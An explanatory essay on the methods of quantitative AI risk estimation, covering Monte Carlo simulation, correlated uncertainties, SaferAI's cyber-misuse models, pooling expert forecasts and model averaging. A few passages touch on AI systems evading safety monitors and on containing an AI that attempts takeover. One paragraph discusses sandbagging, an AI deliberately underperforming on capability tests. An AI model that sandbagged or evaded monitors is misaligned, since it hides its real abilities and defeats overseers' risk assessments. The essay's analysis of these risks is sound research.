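The percentages for the two events are means, and the computer draws each run's values from distributions around them. In one run it might draw fast progress, a 23% chance of an attempt and a 31% chance that the safeguards fail, which gives a 7.1% chance of both. Over many runs the results average 3.1%. The saved states show that runs with fast progress contribute 64% of this average, although they make up only a quarter of all runs.

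The easiest mistake is to draw the pace of progress twice, once for the attempt and once for the safeguards. Some runs then combine terrorists under fast progress with safeguards under slow progress, and the average falls to 2.5%. The program will still run without an error message.

### One loop or two

This procedure calculates a probability in each run but doesn't simulate whether the catastrophe happens. The analyst could simulate that by drawing one more random number per run, and about 3.1% of the runs would then end in catastrophe. But counting those runs is an inefficient way to estimate a small probability. Getting within 10% of the true value with 95% confidence takes about 12,000 runs if the probability is 3.1%, and about 384 million if it is one in a million.

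Simulating the events is worthwhile when the analyst wants to know how large the losses could be, or when the model is too complicated for a formula. She can then use two loops. The outer loop draws values for the things she doesn't know, such as the probability that the safeguards fail. For each of those draws, the inner loop simulates many futures, in which chance determines whether an attack happens, whether it gets through and how many people die. With 1,000 outer draws and 10,000 futures for each, she simulates 10 million futures.

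The result is a thousand risk curves. A single loop that draws everything at once gives only their average, so a risk known to be 10% looks the same as one that is equally likely to be 1% or 19%.

Some quantities could go in either loop. The pace of AI progress, for example, depends partly on facts that researchers haven't discovered and partly on events that haven't happened yet. The choice of loop changes how uncertain the analyst appears to be, but not the average.

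### Two components with one unknown failure rate

Suppose engineers use the same records to estimate the failure rate of two identical pumps. The pumps may fail for unrelated reasons, but if the records make this type of pump look too reliable, the engineers will underestimate the failure rate of both. Nuclear analysts call this the *state-of-knowledge correlation*. George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan described it in 1981 in *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations*. It differs from common-cause failure because someone who knew the true rate would consider the pumps independent.

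Suppose each pump's failure probability, X, has a lognormal distribution with a median of 0.1% and a 95th percentile of 1%. The standard deviation of its logarithm, σ, is ln(10)/1.645, or 1.40. If the computer draws a separate value for each pump, the mean probability that both fail is E[X]², about 1 in 141,000. But the pumps share one unknown rate, so the computer should draw it once and use it for both. The mean is then E[X²], about 1 in 20,000, which is higher by the variance of X, as it was for Eckhardt and Lee's programs. For a lognormal distribution, the ratio of the two answers is exp(σ²), or 7.1 here. With three pumps, a single draw gives an answer about 300 times as high as separate draws, even if the computer caps rates at 100%.

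The effect depends mainly on how wide the distribution is. The table shows the ratio for two components, followed by a rule of thumb from *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), guidance from EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute. The rule gives the largest share of total risk that can come from such pairs before separate draws distort the total by more than 10%.

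| 95th percentile divided by median | Ratio for two components | Largest share of total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 18% |
| 5 | 2.6 | 8% |
| 10 | 7.1 | 2% |
| 30 | 72 | much less than 1% |

In several reactor models that EPRI surveyed, the correlation raised the estimated frequency of core damage by less than 10%, because most of the risk came from other combinations of failures. But the increase can be large for particular accidents, such as several valves rupturing at once.

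Ignoring the correlation makes the spread of the result too narrow as well as the mean too low, according to a 2013 draft of the NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (PRA stands for probabilistic risk assessment). The draft also warns about simplifying large models by discarding combinations of failures whose probability is below a cutoff. If the cutoff were 1 in 100,000, an analyst who used separate draws would discard the combination in which both pumps fail, and every later simulation would omit it.

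This problem probably affects AI risk estimates more than reactor estimates, because the AI ranges are wider and analysts often have to rely on the same few studies. Suppose an analyst takes the miss rates of two monitors from one exercise in which testers tried to get past them. If the testers weren't very good, both rates are too low, so she should draw the error in the exercise once and apply it to both monitors. Separate records for each monitor would weaken the correlation between the two estimates, as EPRI notes for pumps in different systems.

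The factor of seven needs adjusting when failure rates are high, as they often are for AI safeguards. With a median of 1% and a 95th percentile of 10%, a small part of the lognormal distribution lies above 100%. Counting those values as 100% lowers the ratio from 7.1 to 5.7.

### How many runs are enough

In the pump example, the top 5% of draws for a single pump supply about 40% of its mean failure probability. For any lognormal distribution, the share of the mean that comes from values more than z standard deviations above the median, on the logarithmic scale, is

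Φ(σ − z),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For the top 5%, z is 1.645, and Φ(1.40 − 1.645) is 40%.

When an average depends this much on a few draws, the computer has to make a lot of them. To get within a fraction r of the true mean with 95% confidence, it needs roughly

n = (1.96/r)² × (exp(σ²) − 1)

runs. That is about 2,300 for an error of at most 10%, 9,400 for 5% and 234,000 for 1%. Deng (2018), in *Sampling Size Issue in PRA Uncertainty Analysis*, does a similar calculation for a distribution of the same width and gets about 170,000 runs for an error of 1% either way, but at 90% confidence. Estimating the 95th percentile equally well takes about 237,000.

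Estimating the chance that combined safeguards all fail takes far more runs. When both pumps share the same unknown failure rate, the top 5% of draws account for 88% of the mean probability that both fail, and the top 0.1% account for nearly 40%. Getting within 10% of that mean takes about 300,000 runs. If the analyst stops at 1,000, there is a 37% chance that none of her draws comes from the top 0.1%, in which case her estimate will on average be nearly 40% too low. It will also look more precise than it is, because the missing draws would have shown how widely the values vary.

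The analyst can easily check whether she has used enough runs by repeating the simulation with different random numbers. If the answers vary widely, there were too few runs. She can also concentrate the runs on the dangerous cases. If fast progress has a probability of 5% but accounts for most of the risk, she can use it in half the runs, giving each of those a tenth of the normal weight and each of the others 1.9 times the normal weight. Researchers use the same method, called importance sampling, to find rare answers from language models.

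More runs reduce only the simulation error. A million runs will give a very precise average of what the experts believed, including their mistakes.

### An uncertain yearly risk

A shared unknown makes it more likely that two safeguards both fail, but it makes a catastrophe over a long period less likely. Suppose the yearly hazard of an AI catastrophe is constant, and is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%. With a hazard of λ, the probability of a catastrophe within T years is

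1 − exp(−λT).

Over a century, the low hazard gives a 9.5% risk and the high one 86.5%, for an average of 48%. Averaging the hazards first gives 1.05% a year, which implies a century risk of 65%.

| Period | Average of the two risks | Risk from the average hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.04% | 1.04% |
| 10 years | 9.6% | 10.0% |
| 100 years | 48% | 65% |
| 500 years | 70% | 99.5% |

Each year is an alternative route to catastrophe, and all the years share the same unknown hazard. Sharing it lowers the total probability, as a shared driver did for the three routes earlier. The difference is negligible over short periods, so reactor analysts can usually ignore it. For an emergency diesel generator running for 24 hours, Deng calculates the failure probability both ways and gets 1.89% and 1.90%.

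A simulation should draw the hazard once per run and use it for every year. If it draws a new hazard each year, it will produce the 65%.

The average hazard also falls as time passes, even though the true hazard never changes, because each year without a catastrophe is evidence that the hazard is the low one. After fifty such years, the probability that the hazard is the high one drops from 50% to 28%, and the expected hazard drops from 1.05% to 0.63%. This calculation assumes that the hazard is constant, which is doubtful for AI. A more realistic model would draw a path of yearly hazards in each run, with the pace of progress affecting all of them.

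### SaferAI's method

SaferAI has applied much of this procedure to AI-enabled cyberattacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each a combination of an attacker, a target and a type of attack.
2. Model each scenario as the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.
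3. Estimate these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help.
4. Choose measures of AI capability, such as scores on tests of hacking skill.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates with a Monte Carlo simulation.

When a risk is the product of four factors, modest increases in each multiply into a large increase in the total. Suppose 100 attackers each make ten attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success causes $500,000 in damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises all four factors by 50%, the expected damage rises to about $51 million a year.

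For each factor, the experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two limits. The team fits Beta distributions to the probabilities. For quantities such as the number of attackers, it uses a Beta distribution stretched between a minimum a and a maximum b, with a mean of (a + 4m + b)/6, where m is the best guess. A minimum of 10, a best guess of 20 and a maximum of 100 give a mean of about 32.

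In each run, the computer picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's distributions. This preserves the correlation between one person's answers. Suppose one expert thinks AI doubles all four factors and another thinks it changes none of them. Keeping each expert's answers together multiplies the product of the factors by an average of (16 + 1)/2, or 8.5, while picking an expert separately for each factor multiplies it by an average of 1.5⁴, or about 5.1. Drawing the experts equally often amounts to averaging their estimates, which is a disputed way to combine them.

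The method handles other dependences less well. Murray and colleagues say that they don't measure the covariance between the number of attackers and the probability of success, although more people would probably try an attack that usually works. Suppose there are either 100 attempts with a 1% success rate or 500 with a 5% success rate, and the two cases are equally likely. The expected number of successes is 13, but multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate gives only 9. They could have used copulas where they couldn't identify a shared cause, but left them out for simplicity.

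Another problem is that the experts estimate the probability of each step in an attack given only that the previous step succeeded. This gives the right answer if success at one step means that all the earlier steps succeeded too, but the team says that its steps needn't happen in order. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of success against a weak target and a 20% chance against a strong one, and the two targets are equally likely, the true probability of completing all ten is 5.4%, but conditioning only on the previous step gives 1.6%. The team points out that its estimates also depend on the AI system's test scores, which captures some of what the steps have in common, but the scores don't measure how strong a target is.

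### Average damage and actual damage

SaferAI uses a single simulation loop in which all the randomness represents the experts' uncertainty about averages. A footnote describes a possible extension, a second loop that would simulate how much damage attacks do in a particular year. Without that loop, the results are ranges for the *expected* annual damage, which are easy to misread as ranges for the damage in a particular year.

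Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a $100 billion attack, and no damage otherwise. An expert who knows this for certain would put the expected annual damage at exactly $1 billion, with no uncertainty. Yet there would be no damage in 99 years out of 100, and a hundred times the average in the remaining one. The paper's abstract says the method enables claims about the probability that annual damage exceeds some amount, but a single loop can't support such claims.

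Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their three-number estimates cover only uncertainty about the mean, and that this probably understates the total risk when losses have fat tails. They recommend modelling tail risks separately. The stretched Beta distribution adds to the understatement because it has a maximum, and the simulation never draws an average loss above that maximum. If the experts haven't considered an attack that takes down the power grid for a month, the simulation won't account for one either.

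The method also assigns no probability to routes to catastrophe that aren't in the model. Analysts often cover these with a "leak" probability, much like Kaplan and Garrick's category for scenarios the analyst hasn't thought of, but the team set it to zero for simplicity.

### Nine cyber models

A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), reports the results for the nine scenarios, which range from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. It measures AI capability with two tests: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software vulnerabilities. It compares the risk when AI gives attackers no real help with the risk given the best scores in October 2025, and with the risk if AI could solve every task in both tests.

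In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected damage. Systems that could solve every task raised it significantly further. Neither amateurs nor experts consistently gained more from AI, and each of the four factors contributed to the increase in some scenarios. AI helped attackers most with getting into a network, running malicious code and doing the final damage.

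Only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, had estimates from a panel of human experts. The team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to provide about 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, discuss them with the others, and then repeat the process. One expert's estimate for a factor was a third of the value it had without AI, perhaps because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

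This is too much work to repeat for nine scenarios, so the team also used five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as simulated experts, each told to answer as a cybersecurity specialist with a particular background. On the ransomware scenario, their probabilities were on average within 6% of the human panel's. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the human panel's estimated increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times theirs. If the human panel was right, the simulated experts' totals for the other scenarios may be much too low.

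The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence that they were right, because all five are the same model given different descriptions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the five are equivalent to about 1.2 independent experts. They sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI system, even though they were told in the prompt that it could do everything the less capable one could.

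In another check of its method, the team altered three of the twelve baseline probabilities it gave to a human reviewer, along with the reasons for them. One change raised the probability that attackers manage to run their code from 50% to 85%, and the reviewer suggested 60%. He also objected to the other two changes. But he had been warned that some of the figures might be false, which reviewers usually aren't.

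Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions for now, and that seems right. Neither test measures social engineering, for example, although one of the scenarios is phishing. But the models do make checkable predictions. One predicts that ransomware attacks per attacker will rise substantially once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and the team thinks the rise would be large enough for security companies to notice. If it doesn't happen, the experts' estimates or the model must be wrong, but it may be hard to tell which because AI systems and defences are changing at the same time.

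### Finding the inputs that matter most

The analyst can also use the saved runs to find which inputs the result depends on. This *sensitivity analysis* helps the analyst decide what to study next. EPRI says that in most assessments a small number of inputs account for most of the uncertainty.

The simplest approach is to move one input at a time from its 5th to its 95th percentile, keep the others fixed, and rank the inputs by how much the result changes. A more thorough measure is the share of the result's variance that an input X explains,

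Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y),

where Y is the result, or its logarithm if the results range over many orders of magnitude. To estimate this, the analyst sorts the runs by the value of X, divides them into groups and sees how much the average result varies from group to group.

Take SaferAI's four factors, with lognormal distributions invented for illustration:

| Factor | 95th percentile divided by median | Share of variance (logarithmic scale) |
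|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 3 | 15% |
| Attempts per attacker | 2 | 6% |
| Probability of success | 3 | 15% |
| Damage per success | 10 | 65% |

The 95th percentile of the total damage is about 17 times its median. Learning the damage per success exactly would reduce that ratio to about 5, while learning the number of attempts would reduce it only to about 16. The analyst should therefore spend her time on estimating the damage per success.

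Murray and colleagues expect quantities to matter more than probabilities at first, because quantities have no upper limit. Consistent with this, their human experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and the disagreement grew as the AI system could solve harder tasks.

Changing one input at a time can hide the importance of a common driver. In the terrorism example, going from slow to fast progress raises the chance of an attempt from 5% to 20% and the chance that the safeguards fail from 10% to 40%. Changing either chance alone, with the other at its average, makes the catastrophe four times as likely. Changing the pace of progress raises both chances together and makes the catastrophe sixteen times as likely, from 0.5% to 8%. Analysts should therefore vary each common driver as well as the inputs it affects.

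The input that causes the most uncertainty isn't necessarily the best one to act on. When the risk is a product of four factors, halving any of them halves the risk, however uncertain its value is. Governments may find it much easier to reduce the number of successful attacks than to learn how much damage the worst one would do. An input can also account for most of the variance without affecting a decision, if the risk is unacceptable across the input's whole range.

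Whether tests of AI systems measure what those systems can do may matter more to a risk estimate than anything else, but few models include it. A system might score badly because the testers didn't try hard enough, or because it deliberately underperformed, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Murray and colleagues expect that if they added this possibility to their model, its probability would matter more than any other parameter, because tests that understate a system's abilities would make them underestimate the risk in every scenario at once. Suppose a system's scores imply an expected $1 billion of damage a year, but there is a 20% chance that its true abilities imply $10 billion. The expected damage is then $2.8 billion a year, and nearly three-quarters of that comes from the possibility that the tests are wrong.

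## Combining experts and models that disagree

SaferAI's simulation picks one expert at random in each run, so its result is the ordinary average of what the experts believe. Many forecasters prefer a different average, the *geometric mean of odds*. To calculate it, the analyst turns each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the n experts' odds together, takes the nth root and turns the result back into a probability:

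O = (O₁ × O₂ × … × Oₙ)^(1/n), P = O/(1 + O).

If one expert says 1% and another says 10%, the arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. The gap between the two means widens as the experts' answers move further apart, and it reached a factor of six in one well-known estimate of AI risk.

### How one survey produced an estimate of 1.6%

That estimate comes from *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 entry in a competition run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker. The author, a health economist, asked 42 readers of forums where people often discuss AI risk for the probabilities of six steps much like Carlsmith's, assuming someone invents AGI. The average answers ranged from 57%, for a power-seeking AI growing strong enough to disempower nearly everyone, to 97%, for strong incentives to build such systems. The product of the six averages was 18.7%. When the author asked for the overall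 probability directly, the average answer was 23.2%.

The author then used the spread of answers to represent the uncertainty in each step. In each of 5,000 runs, a computer picked one respondent's answer to the first step, another's to the second, and so on, and multiplied the six answers. The resulting risk was below 3% in just over half of the runs and above 35% in 7.6% of them. The geometric mean of odds across all runs was 1.6%.

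The author explains that high and low answers don't cancel out in a chain. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and the result is still 1.3% if the sixth step is certain. People tend to overlook this when they imagine a chain of uncertain steps, so they expect the typical result to be close to the average. This part of the argument is correct, because a few very risky possibilities can keep the average high even when most are fairly safe.

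The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no sign of aliens. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the universe would contain 10 billion other civilizations or none. The average is 5 billion, but there is a 50% chance of none, so finding none shouldn't be puzzling.

### Why the average risk is higher

The comparison with aliens fails because each run of the AI simulation produces a probability, while an average number of civilizations is not one. Someone who is unsure which of several probabilities is right should bet at the arithmetic mean of those probabilities, as the ticket example showed at the start. Readers of the essay soon pointed out that its own results rule out 1.6%. A 7.6% chance that the risk is above 35% contributes at least 7.6% × 35%, or 2.66%, to the mean, even if the risk is zero in all other cases. The arithmetic mean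 of the 5,000 runs was 9.65%.

That mean can be found without a simulation, because when the steps are drawn independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the means. At a reader's request, the author multiplied the arithmetic means of the six steps and got 9.74%. The small difference from the simulated mean is probably due to missing answers. The original 18.7% was higher because the author had used the geometric mean of odds for each step, which gives heavy weight to answers such as 99.9%. The estimate fell from 18.7% to about 9.7% and then to 1.6% because the kind of average changed twice.

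The 1.6% also depended on a few extreme answers. When the author dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean of odds rose to about 7%.

The author replied that the geometric mean of odds was only a weak preference and that the main point was the distribution. The average of a distribution can be an unlikely value, so a government that prepares for a medium risk may be preparing for one that we are unlikely to face. The author recommends planning separately for low and high risk and spending more on finding out which one we face. In the survey, the most informative question seemed to be whether people could contain an AI system that tried to take over.

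The author also gave the example of a house with a 10% risk of fire each year. A builder mentions that an electrician called Smith wired some of the houses in the area, and that these have a 50% risk while the others have 1%. For the average to be 10%, Smith must have wired about 18% of the houses. This is useful to an owner, who can find out who did the wiring and then either replace it or stop worrying. But an insurer who can't tell which houses Smith wired still has to charge for a 10% risk. The geometric mean of odds gives 2.3%, which is no use to either of them, and an insurer who used it would pay out more than four times what it collected. The owner needs the distribution to work out what an inspection is worth, and the insurer needs the arithmetic mean to decide what to charge.

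### Keeping each person's answers together

Readers also objected that the simulation takes each step from a different person, which breaks the link between one person's answers. SaferAI's method preserves that link. The objection applies whichever average one prefers. Suppose one expert gives 90% to each of the six steps and another gives 40%, so their totals are 53% and 0.4%. A simulation that mixes their answers will hardly ever reproduce either expert's view.

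The table shows what this does to the combined estimate, alongside the same four calculations for the survey.

| | Two experts, arithmetic mean | Two experts, geometric mean of odds | Survey, arithmetic mean | Survey, geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's answers kept together | 26.8% | 6.4% | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed | 7.5% | 4.8% | 9.7% | 1.6% |

The author found fairly weak correlations between the survey answers and argued that mixing different people's answers had lowered the result only from 2.3% to 1.6%, which is small when the uncertainty covers a factor of ten or more. But those figures use the geometric mean of odds, which obscures most of the effect. With the arithmetic mean, keeping each person's answers together raises the estimate from 9.7% to 17.3%, slightly above the Future Fund's own 15%, which the essay had set out to challenge.

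Whether to mix the experts' answers depends on why they disagree. If one expert is more worried at every step because she thinks AI systems will be much more capable, her answers should be kept together, because finding out that she was wrong about the first step should also reduce our trust in her other five answers. If the experts know about different subjects, it makes more sense to take the probability of theft from a security specialist and the probability of weak regulation from a lawyer. An analyst who can't tell which is the case can keep the answers together in half the runs and mix them in the other half, which gives 17.2% for the two experts.

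None of this makes 17.3% a good estimate of the risk. The respondents volunteered on forums where many people worry about AI risk, and the author admits that some questions were ambiguous.

### When to use each average

*Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who knows nothing about a subject and asks two experts for a probability. One says 1% and the other says 10%. If she thinks one of them is right but has no idea which, she is in the same position as the fire insurer, and the arithmetic mean of 5.5% is the only answer consistent with her beliefs.

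But two forecasters can also disagree because each knows something the other doesn't. Suppose one has only general knowledge and gives an event 10%, while the other has inside information and gives it 1 in 1,000. The arithmetic mean is about 5%. It is still about 5% if the insider says 1 in 10,000, so it barely reflects how strong her evidence is. The geometric mean of odds gives 1.04% in the first case and 0.33% in the second.

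The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to extreme estimates, which is dangerous if the confident person is wrong. Suppose one surveyor says there is a 50% chance that a house will collapse tonight, and another puts the chance at 1 in 10 trillion. The geometric mean of their odds is about 1 in 3 million, but sleeping there would still be too risky.

The geometric mean of odds has an attractive property called *external Bayesianity*. If everyone agrees on how strong a piece of evidence is, they get the same result whether they combine their probabilities before or after taking it into account. Suppose the two experts who say 1% and 10% see a warning sign that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. Using the geometric mean of odds, their combined probability is 25% in either order. Using the arithmetic mean of probabilities, it is 37% if they average first and 31%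 if they average afterwards.

This happens because the experts' weights were left unchanged, not because the arithmetic mean is flawed. The expert who said 10% gave the warning sign a higher probability than her colleague did, so when it appears, we have reason to trust her more. By Bayes' theorem, her weight should rise from 50% to 64%. With the new weights, averaging after the update also gives 37%.

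The geometric method has its own inconsistency, because its answer depends on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. Suppose two experts agree that the probability of an AI catastrophe is 10%. One attributes 9 percentage points to misuse and 1 to loss of control, and the other does the reverse. If the analyst combines their totals, she gets 10%. She could instead treat misuse, loss of control and no catastrophe as three separate outcomes, take the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each, and rescale the results to add up to 100%. Before rescaling, misuse and loss of control are each 3% and no catastrophe is 90%, so the rescaled probability of a catastrophe is 6.25%. The experts' disagreement about the cause has lowered a total that they agreed on. The arithmetic mean gives 10% either way.

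For AI catastrophe, the arithmetic mean seems the better starting point. The people who disagree most have usually read the same papers and heard each other's arguments, sometimes for months, as in the 2022 tournament. They disagree mainly because they hold different theories of how AI will develop, which can't all be right. The usual objection to the arithmetic mean is that one alarmist can dominate it, since a single answer of 90% among ten experts guarantees a result of at least 9%. An analyst who thinks this person deserves less than a tenth of the weight should say so and reduce it, rather than use the geometric mean of odds, which reduces the person's influence without requiring a reason.

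### What the forecasting record supports

The evidence for the geometric mean of odds comes mostly from questions about current affairs. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues compared several ways of combining forecasts that about 1,300 people had made on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the arithmetic mean or the median. Pushing the result further towards 0% or 100%, called *extremizing*, made it more accurate still.

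A forum user later repeated the comparison on 847 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The table gives the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| | All forecasts equal | More weight on recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
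| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |

The geometric mean of odds again scored best, but giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the score by about twice as much as changing the averaging method did. The advantage was smaller among the 330 most recent questions, at 0.090 against 0.094. A 1978 experiment by David Seaver had groups of four answer trivia questions and found little difference between the two methods.

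These results may not carry over to very rare events. When all the forecasts are between 10% and 90%, the two averages usually differ by less than 3 percentage points. They differ most when some forecasts are close to zero, but few questions with known answers have forecasts that low. The averages can't be tested on AI catastrophes directly, because there is no set of cases in which some catastrophes happened and others didn't.

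Extremizing is particularly risky here. It works because forecasters often hold separate pieces of evidence. Suppose two people start from 50%, see different evidence, and both arrive at 70%. Someone who had seen both pieces would arrive at 84%, which is the result of squaring the pooled odds.

Now suppose they both start from a base rate of 1% and their separate evidence brings each of them to 5%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would say about 22%. Squaring the pooled odds gives 0.3%, because the formula pushes any answer below 50% towards zero. The analyst has to push the estimate away from the base rate instead of away from 50%, but people don't agree on the base rate for AI catastrophe. Extremizing by raising the odds to the power of 2.5 also made forecasts less accurate on some of the Metaculus data, by one of the two measures the forum user tried.

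### Errors that experts share

Averaging experts' estimates cannot remove a mistake they all make. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler's 1985 paper *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* gives a formula for how many independent sources a group of correlated sources is equivalent to. By this formula, 100 sources correlated at 0.5 are equivalent to about two independent ones.

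Suppose 42 experts give a pooled probability of 5%, and the error in each expert's log-odds has a standard deviation of 1.5. If the errors are independent, the 95% range for the true probability is about 3% to 8%. If they have a correlation of 0.5, the range is about 0.6% to 30%. Correlated errors would also bring the experts' answers closer together, which would make the panel look more reliable even though its estimate was less certain.

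An analyst can use the same model to decide whom to ask next. If ten experts' errors are correlated at 0.5, adding another 32 who share their background barely raises the panel's effective number of independent experts. Adding one equally accurate expert whose errors are unrelated to theirs raises it from 1.8 to 2.8.

When experts differ in accuracy and their errors are correlated, the best weight for a less accurate expert can be negative. Suppose Anna says 1% and Ben says 10%, Ben's typical error is twice Anna's, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. If their estimates are averaged in log-odds, the best weights are 133% for Anna and minus 33% for Ben, which gives a combined estimate of 0.45%, below both answers. Because their errors usually go in the same direction and Ben's are usually bigger, his higher answer suggests that both are too high. If the correlation is 0.3, the weights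 are 89% and 11% and the estimate is 1.3%. For AI risk, nobody knows these correlations well enough to justify a negative weight, so roughly equal weights are safer.

The tournament's forecasts of AI progress show what a shared error looks like. The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up compared them with events up to mid-2025. These are the average probabilities that participants had given to what happened:

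| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| An AI system reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four, and the superforecasters were further off. Any average of the two groups' forecasts would still have given each outcome a probability below 50%.

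An analyst might use the results to decide how much to trust each group about catastrophe. The experts' probabilities for the four outcomes multiply to about 65 times the superforecasters'. If the outcomes were independent and she began by trusting the groups equally, she should now give the experts 98% of the weight. The experts' median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12% and the superforecasters' was 2.13%, so her combined estimate would rise from 7.1% to 11.9%.

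But all four outcomes depend on the pace of AI progress, so someone who misjudged it would probably get all four wrong. If the four together count as only one independent test, the ratio falls from 65 to about 2.8, the experts get 74% of the weight and the combined estimate is 9.4%. Even that may be too much weight, because a person can be right about how fast AI will improve and wrong about whether it will be dangerous. The follow-up found no clear link between people's accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

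### Testing experts before weighting them

A fairer test covers many different things. In the *classical model* of the risk analyst Roger Cooke, experts first answer questions from their own field, giving a range for each answer. The analyst already knows the true answers or will soon learn them. The method then gives more weight to experts whose ranges contain the truth about as often as they should, and among those, to the ones with narrower ranges.

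Suppose two experts each give 90% ranges for 20 quantities. The first expert's ranges contain the true value 17 times. A well-calibrated person would do that badly or worse about a third of the time, so this result is no reason to give her less weight. The second expert's ranges contain the true value only ten times. A well-calibrated person would do that badly or worse about once in 140,000 tries, so this expert should get almost no weight, however eminent.

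For AI, the test questions could cover how many novices will complete a laboratory task with a model's help, how often monitors will miss simulated attacks, or how many ransomware attacks companies will report next year. The answers should depend on different factors. Otherwise, high scores will mostly go to whoever guessed the pace of AI progress correctly.

Testing people on small probabilities takes far more questions. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether events that an expert calls 1% likely happen 1% or 3% of the time. With 100 such questions, she would expect one event or three, and chance could easily produce either. With about 300 unrelated questions, she would expect three or nine, which is usually enough to tell the difference. No expert on AI risk has a record like that. These tests can identify badly overconfident people, but they can't show which expert's 1% estimates are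 accurate.

### Averaging several models

The participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop largely agreed that the field will need several risk models instead of one. Models that rest on incompatible assumptions are like experts with incompatible theories, so the arithmetic mean applies to them too. If wₘ is the probability that model m is the right one, then

P(C) = Σ wₘ × P(C | m).

*Bayesian model averaging* updates the weights as evidence arrives. It multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model assigned to that evidence, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. Weather forecasters have used it to produce forecasts that are well calibrated and more precise than the raw output of their models.

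Weather forecasters find out every day which model did best, but an AI risk model that predicts only catastrophes can go untested for years. Suppose one model gives a 0.1% annual probability of catastrophe and another gives 1%, and they start with equal weights. After five years without a catastrophe, the first model's weight would rise only to 51%.

The analyst learns much more if the models also predict smaller events. Suppose the model with the lower risk gives a 20% chance each year of a serious incident, such as an AI system breaking into a company's network, and the other gives 60%. If such an incident happens in each of the next two years, the weight of the pessimistic model rises from 50% to 90%, and the average annual risk of catastrophe rises from 0.55% to 0.91%. The new average still relies on the pessimistic model being right about how often incidents lead to catastrophes, which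 two incidents can't show.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that analysts can be more confident when models built on different assumptions give similar results. But many published models of AI catastrophe are versions of Carlsmith's chain, including the MTAIR software and the survey behind *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. Suppose eight versions of one chain each give 2% and a model with a different structure gives 20%. Weighting all nine equally gives 4%, while giving each structure half the weight gives 11%. Dividing the weight among the structures first makes more sense, because otherwise anyone could lower the estimate by publishing more versions of the chain.

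Jackson and colleagues also point out that models can give different estimates of a risk and still support the same response. One model might put the expected damage from cyberattacks at $1 billion a year and another at $20 billion, while both show that screening users prevents more damage than faster patching. That is enough for a government to choose between the two measures, but a regulator who has to decide whether the damage exceeds a legal limit of $5 billion must judge how much weight each model deserves.

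## Allowing for error in the model itself

Averaging several models helps only if at least one of them is roughly right. They could all be wrong because of an arithmetic mistake, a missing route to catastrophe or a misunderstanding of how AI systems behave. This matters most when an estimate is very low. If someone argues that a disaster has a one in a billion chance, and there is a one in a thousand chance of a serious mistake in the argument, most of the risk may come from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

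### Correcting for a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen with A true or with A false, and adding the two cases gives

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

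Suppose a developer uses a model to estimate that the risk of catastrophe from a new AI system is one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is, the possibility of error adds a risk of 1 in 10,000. The developer's estimate then accounts for only about 1% of the total risk. Lowering that estimate to one in a billion would barely change the total, but having someone check the model could change it substantially.

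The correction has little effect on high estimates. With the same allowances, an estimate of 10% becomes 9.9%. Most estimates of the total risk from AI are at least a few tenths of a percent, so the correction matters more for claims that a particular system is very safe. One example is the claim that ten safety techniques fail together once in 10 billion cases, which relies on the techniques being independent.

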